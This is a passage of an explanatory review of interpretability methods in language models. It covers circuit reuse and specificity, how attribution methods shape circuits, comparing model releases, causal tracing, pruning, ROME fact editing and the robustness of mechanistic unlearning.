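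If superposition were the main obstacle, features should recur more than neurons do. In the Gemma model they recurred only slightly more, with average reuse of 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and most of the difference came from addition. The specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28.3% of the original accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits, which makes them easier to read. These results are preliminary because they come from one model and one family of dictionaries. The ablations also left the dictionaries' errors in place, and in one layer those errors accounted for 53% of the variation in the activations.

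The attribution method affects which components appear in a circuit at least as much as the task does. For the same task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and RelP had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Someone who compared two published circuits without checking which methods produced them could easily mistake a difference in method for a difference between tasks.

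Li and Subramani point out that shared components may also be a sign of a well-organised model, since a network that can apply one retrieval operation to many tasks doesn't need to learn it separately for each one. Whether sharing is a problem depends on why someone wants the circuit.

### Comparing two releases

A developer who wants to know what changed between two versions of a model can often start with coarse evidence. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version fine-tuned on medical text. The tasks were to choose the right definition of a medical term and to decide whether a word in a health record was jargon.

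The medical model did slightly worse on definitions (74.1% against 76.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals) and clearly worse on identifying jargon (53.1% against 58.8%). In 367 of the 368 jargon questions that only the medical model got wrong, it had labeled an ordinary word as jargon.

Keng and Sun then measured how much each head and MLP layer added directly to the score of each answer, and how often that contribution alone favoured the right answer. They ranked the components by this accuracy in both models and compared the rankings with a correlation that gives most weight to the top ranks. The correlation was 0.72 for definitions and 0.59 for identifying jargon. They interpret this to mean that fine-tuning left the knowledge mostly where it was and changed how strongly certain components influence the answer. When they learned a new multiplier for each component's contribution,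 the medical model caught up with the general one.

This is enough to suggest what kind of change occurred, but the method measures only direct contributions, so it could attribute a change in an early layer to later heads. The success of the multipliers is also fairly weak evidence about location, because if a model outputs "jargon" too often, almost any correction that makes it do so less often will improve it.

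The developer needs retention and reversion tests to find out which changed *weights* matter. Testing whole blocks is enough if the decision is about whole blocks. In the medical audit, for instance, it was clear without a circuit that undoing the MLP update removed too much medical skill to be a good repair.

### Choosing where to look next

Weak evidence is acceptable for this purpose, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. A fast estimate that finds half of the important neurons is a good start.

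Causal tracing, a patching method from 2022, shows what such a search can find. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". In one example, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original outputs of a few neighbouring MLP layers at one token and measures how much of the probability comes back. According to *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), these measurements drew attention to early and middle MLP layers at the last token of the subject. Edits at that token work better on average than edits at another token.

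A lead has to narrow the search, though, and high reuse doesn't guarantee that. A circuit that contains 24 of 26 MLP layers on every prompt is very consistent but leaves nearly all the MLP layers to check. It would make sense to run the same search on a few unrelated tasks and start with the units that appear only for the task of interest. With this method, the addition circuit would have given a good lead, but most of the others would not.

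Leads can also go out of date if the model is still in training. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) examines components that researchers locate before an update and rely on afterwards. It reports that gradient-based methods were better at predicting some of the components that would matter after the update.

### Pruning

Pruning deletes parts of a model to make it smaller or faster. The researcher needs to know how well the model handles everything users will ask of it with all those parts removed, but doesn't need to know what the parts do.

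Scores for single parts can't establish this, because parts that look dispensable one at a time may be essential together, as eleven of GPT-2 small's MLP layers were for the Mary and John task. A high attribution score isn't a reliable reason to keep a unit either, since removing the recurring Mary and John neurons did no harm. A part that is unnecessary for one task may also be essential to another.

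The replacement value should match what the pruned model will contain. If the developer intends to leave a constant in place of the deleted part, mean or optimal ablation is a better guide than zero ablation. Keeping a constant adds almost no memory or compute.

### Making a targeted edit

It seems natural that someone who wants to change a fact should edit the weights where the model stores it. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Their main editing method was ROME, which makes a small change to one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They scored each edit by how far it raised the probability p of the new answer, as a fraction of the possible rise:

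rewrite score = (p after − p before) / (1 − p before)

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" edited each fact at several layers and compared edit success with the causal tracing results at the same layers. At layer 6, the usual place for ROME edits, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

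The second comparison leaves little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so much of the variation probably comes from that layer. But they repeated the analysis with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. There, the layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, which left more to explain, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

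"Does Localization Inform Editing?" suggests that many layers could hold a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. It also concludes that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing finds where the activations carry a fact during a run, while editing requires a place where changing the weights will alter the answer.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, replied that the result depends on what researchers locate. They argue that methods which score components by their effect on the output favour those that extract a fact and format it as an answer. These methods give less credit to the earlier MLP layers that look the fact up, which they argue are the layers someone editing the model should change.

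To test this, they edited three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. They found the lookup layers by training probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations and choosing the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then fine-tuned those layers, the parts that causal tracing identified, random parts, or the whole model.

When the questions about the athletes were multiple-choice, the edits to the lookup layers carried over far better than any others. In a harsher test, each edited model was retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and then asked about the other half. The models edited at the locations chosen by causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for the models edited at the lookup layers. Probes could still read almost all the original sports from the early layers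 of the causal-tracing models, so those edits had mostly hidden the facts.

The two studies are compatible because Hase and colleagues checked paraphrases and related facts, but not whether the old fact could return. Edits at many locations can change the answer to a prompt, but the location matters more when the aim is to remove the information. The lookup layers are whole MLP layers, as coarse as any unit in a component circuit, so in this case knowing what the units did helped more than making them smaller.

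However, the location of the edits made little difference when Guo and colleagues changed the sport of every basketball, baseball or American football player at once. On a second set of facts, retraining recovered almost nothing, whichever parts of the model they had edited.

Unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model, raises the same question. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, found in controlled experiments that no fixed set of weights has to change for unlearning to work. Such studies are hard to interpret because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores its facts. A failure could mean that location doesn't matter or that the researchers had the wrong location.

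In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this by choosing the location themselves. They took 1,200 profiles of fictional people from an existing collection, divided them into six groups and trained the personal details into models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Training on each group's details could update only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. An unlearning method then had to remove the details of three groups and keep those of the other three.

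Boglioni and colleagues measured precision as the probability that a randomly chosen storage weight shows more sign of editing than a randomly chosen other weight, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while an "oracle" method, for which they specified the weights to edit, scored 0.915. The best existing method still suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle. But when they trained the edited models to answer questions about other people's details, some of the suppressed addresses came back, fewest with the oracle.

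The result supports Guo and colleagues' view that a precise edit lasts longer, but less strongly than the precision scores suggest. The oracle was restricted to editing the right weights, so its high precision score was nearly guaranteed. It also used a different training objective from the other methods, and on phone numbers and driving licences the best existing method resisted the attack as well as the oracle did. The experiment also scattered a person's details over random weights, which ordinary training probably doesn't do.

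Even a well-aimed edit can damage knowledge worth keeping if that knowledge shares structure with the unwanted knowledge. For *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small language models on Wikipedia. Biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in each layer for part of the training, which ranged from none to all of it across the models. The longer this restriction applied, the more distinct a model's activations on biology articles were from those on other articles.

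Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods and compared the damage to other topics at the same level of forgetting. Under two of the methods, the damage to the most separated models was about a quarter of the damage to the least separated. Under the third, the least separated model had 1.3 times as much damage as the most separated, and the error ranges overlapped. The special training also concentrated biology knowledge in a few components, so location changed along with separation, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't vary separation alone.

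For a targeted edit, the researcher needs more than a high recovered fraction. They also need evidence about what the part does or where training stored the information, and a specificity test on the abilities that should survive. The edit also has to hold up under other question formats and after some retraining. Neuron circuits are a better starting point than component circuits, but ablating one can still damage other tasks. In the Gemma model, addition, the colour questions and both science sets lost 26% to 31% of their accuracy when another task's neuron circuit was ablated.

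Steering is less demanding, because it adds a direction to the activations during a run and leaves the weights unchanged. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to steering, since two tasks can use different directions within the same layer.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

Prediction needs the most evidence, and using finer units doesn't guarantee it. A neuron circuit built from 1,000 prompts covers about 4% of a typical prompt's own circuit, so it is a poor guide to which neurons the next prompt will use. A component circuit covers most of the next prompt's circuit, but it would cover about as much of the circuit for a prompt from a different task.

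A description of the steps, such as "find the repeated name and avoid it", carries over to new prompts. Wang and colleagues used that description to correctly predict which extra sentence would make GPT-2 small choose the wrong name more often. But it doesn't include the effect of the object in the sentence on the choice, which Zhang and colleagues discovered only by studying the model's mistakes. The connections between Anthropic's "green" features also led to a correct prediction, though on a single prompt.

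Before relying on a circuit for prediction, a researcher should therefore write down what it implies for prompts outside the original set, including some the model is likely to get wrong, and then run them. All the evidence here comes from short answers. Li and Subramani's six tasks include no multi-step problems or long pieces of writing, so even a circuit that passed such a test on them would give little basis for predicting what a model does over a page of reasoning.
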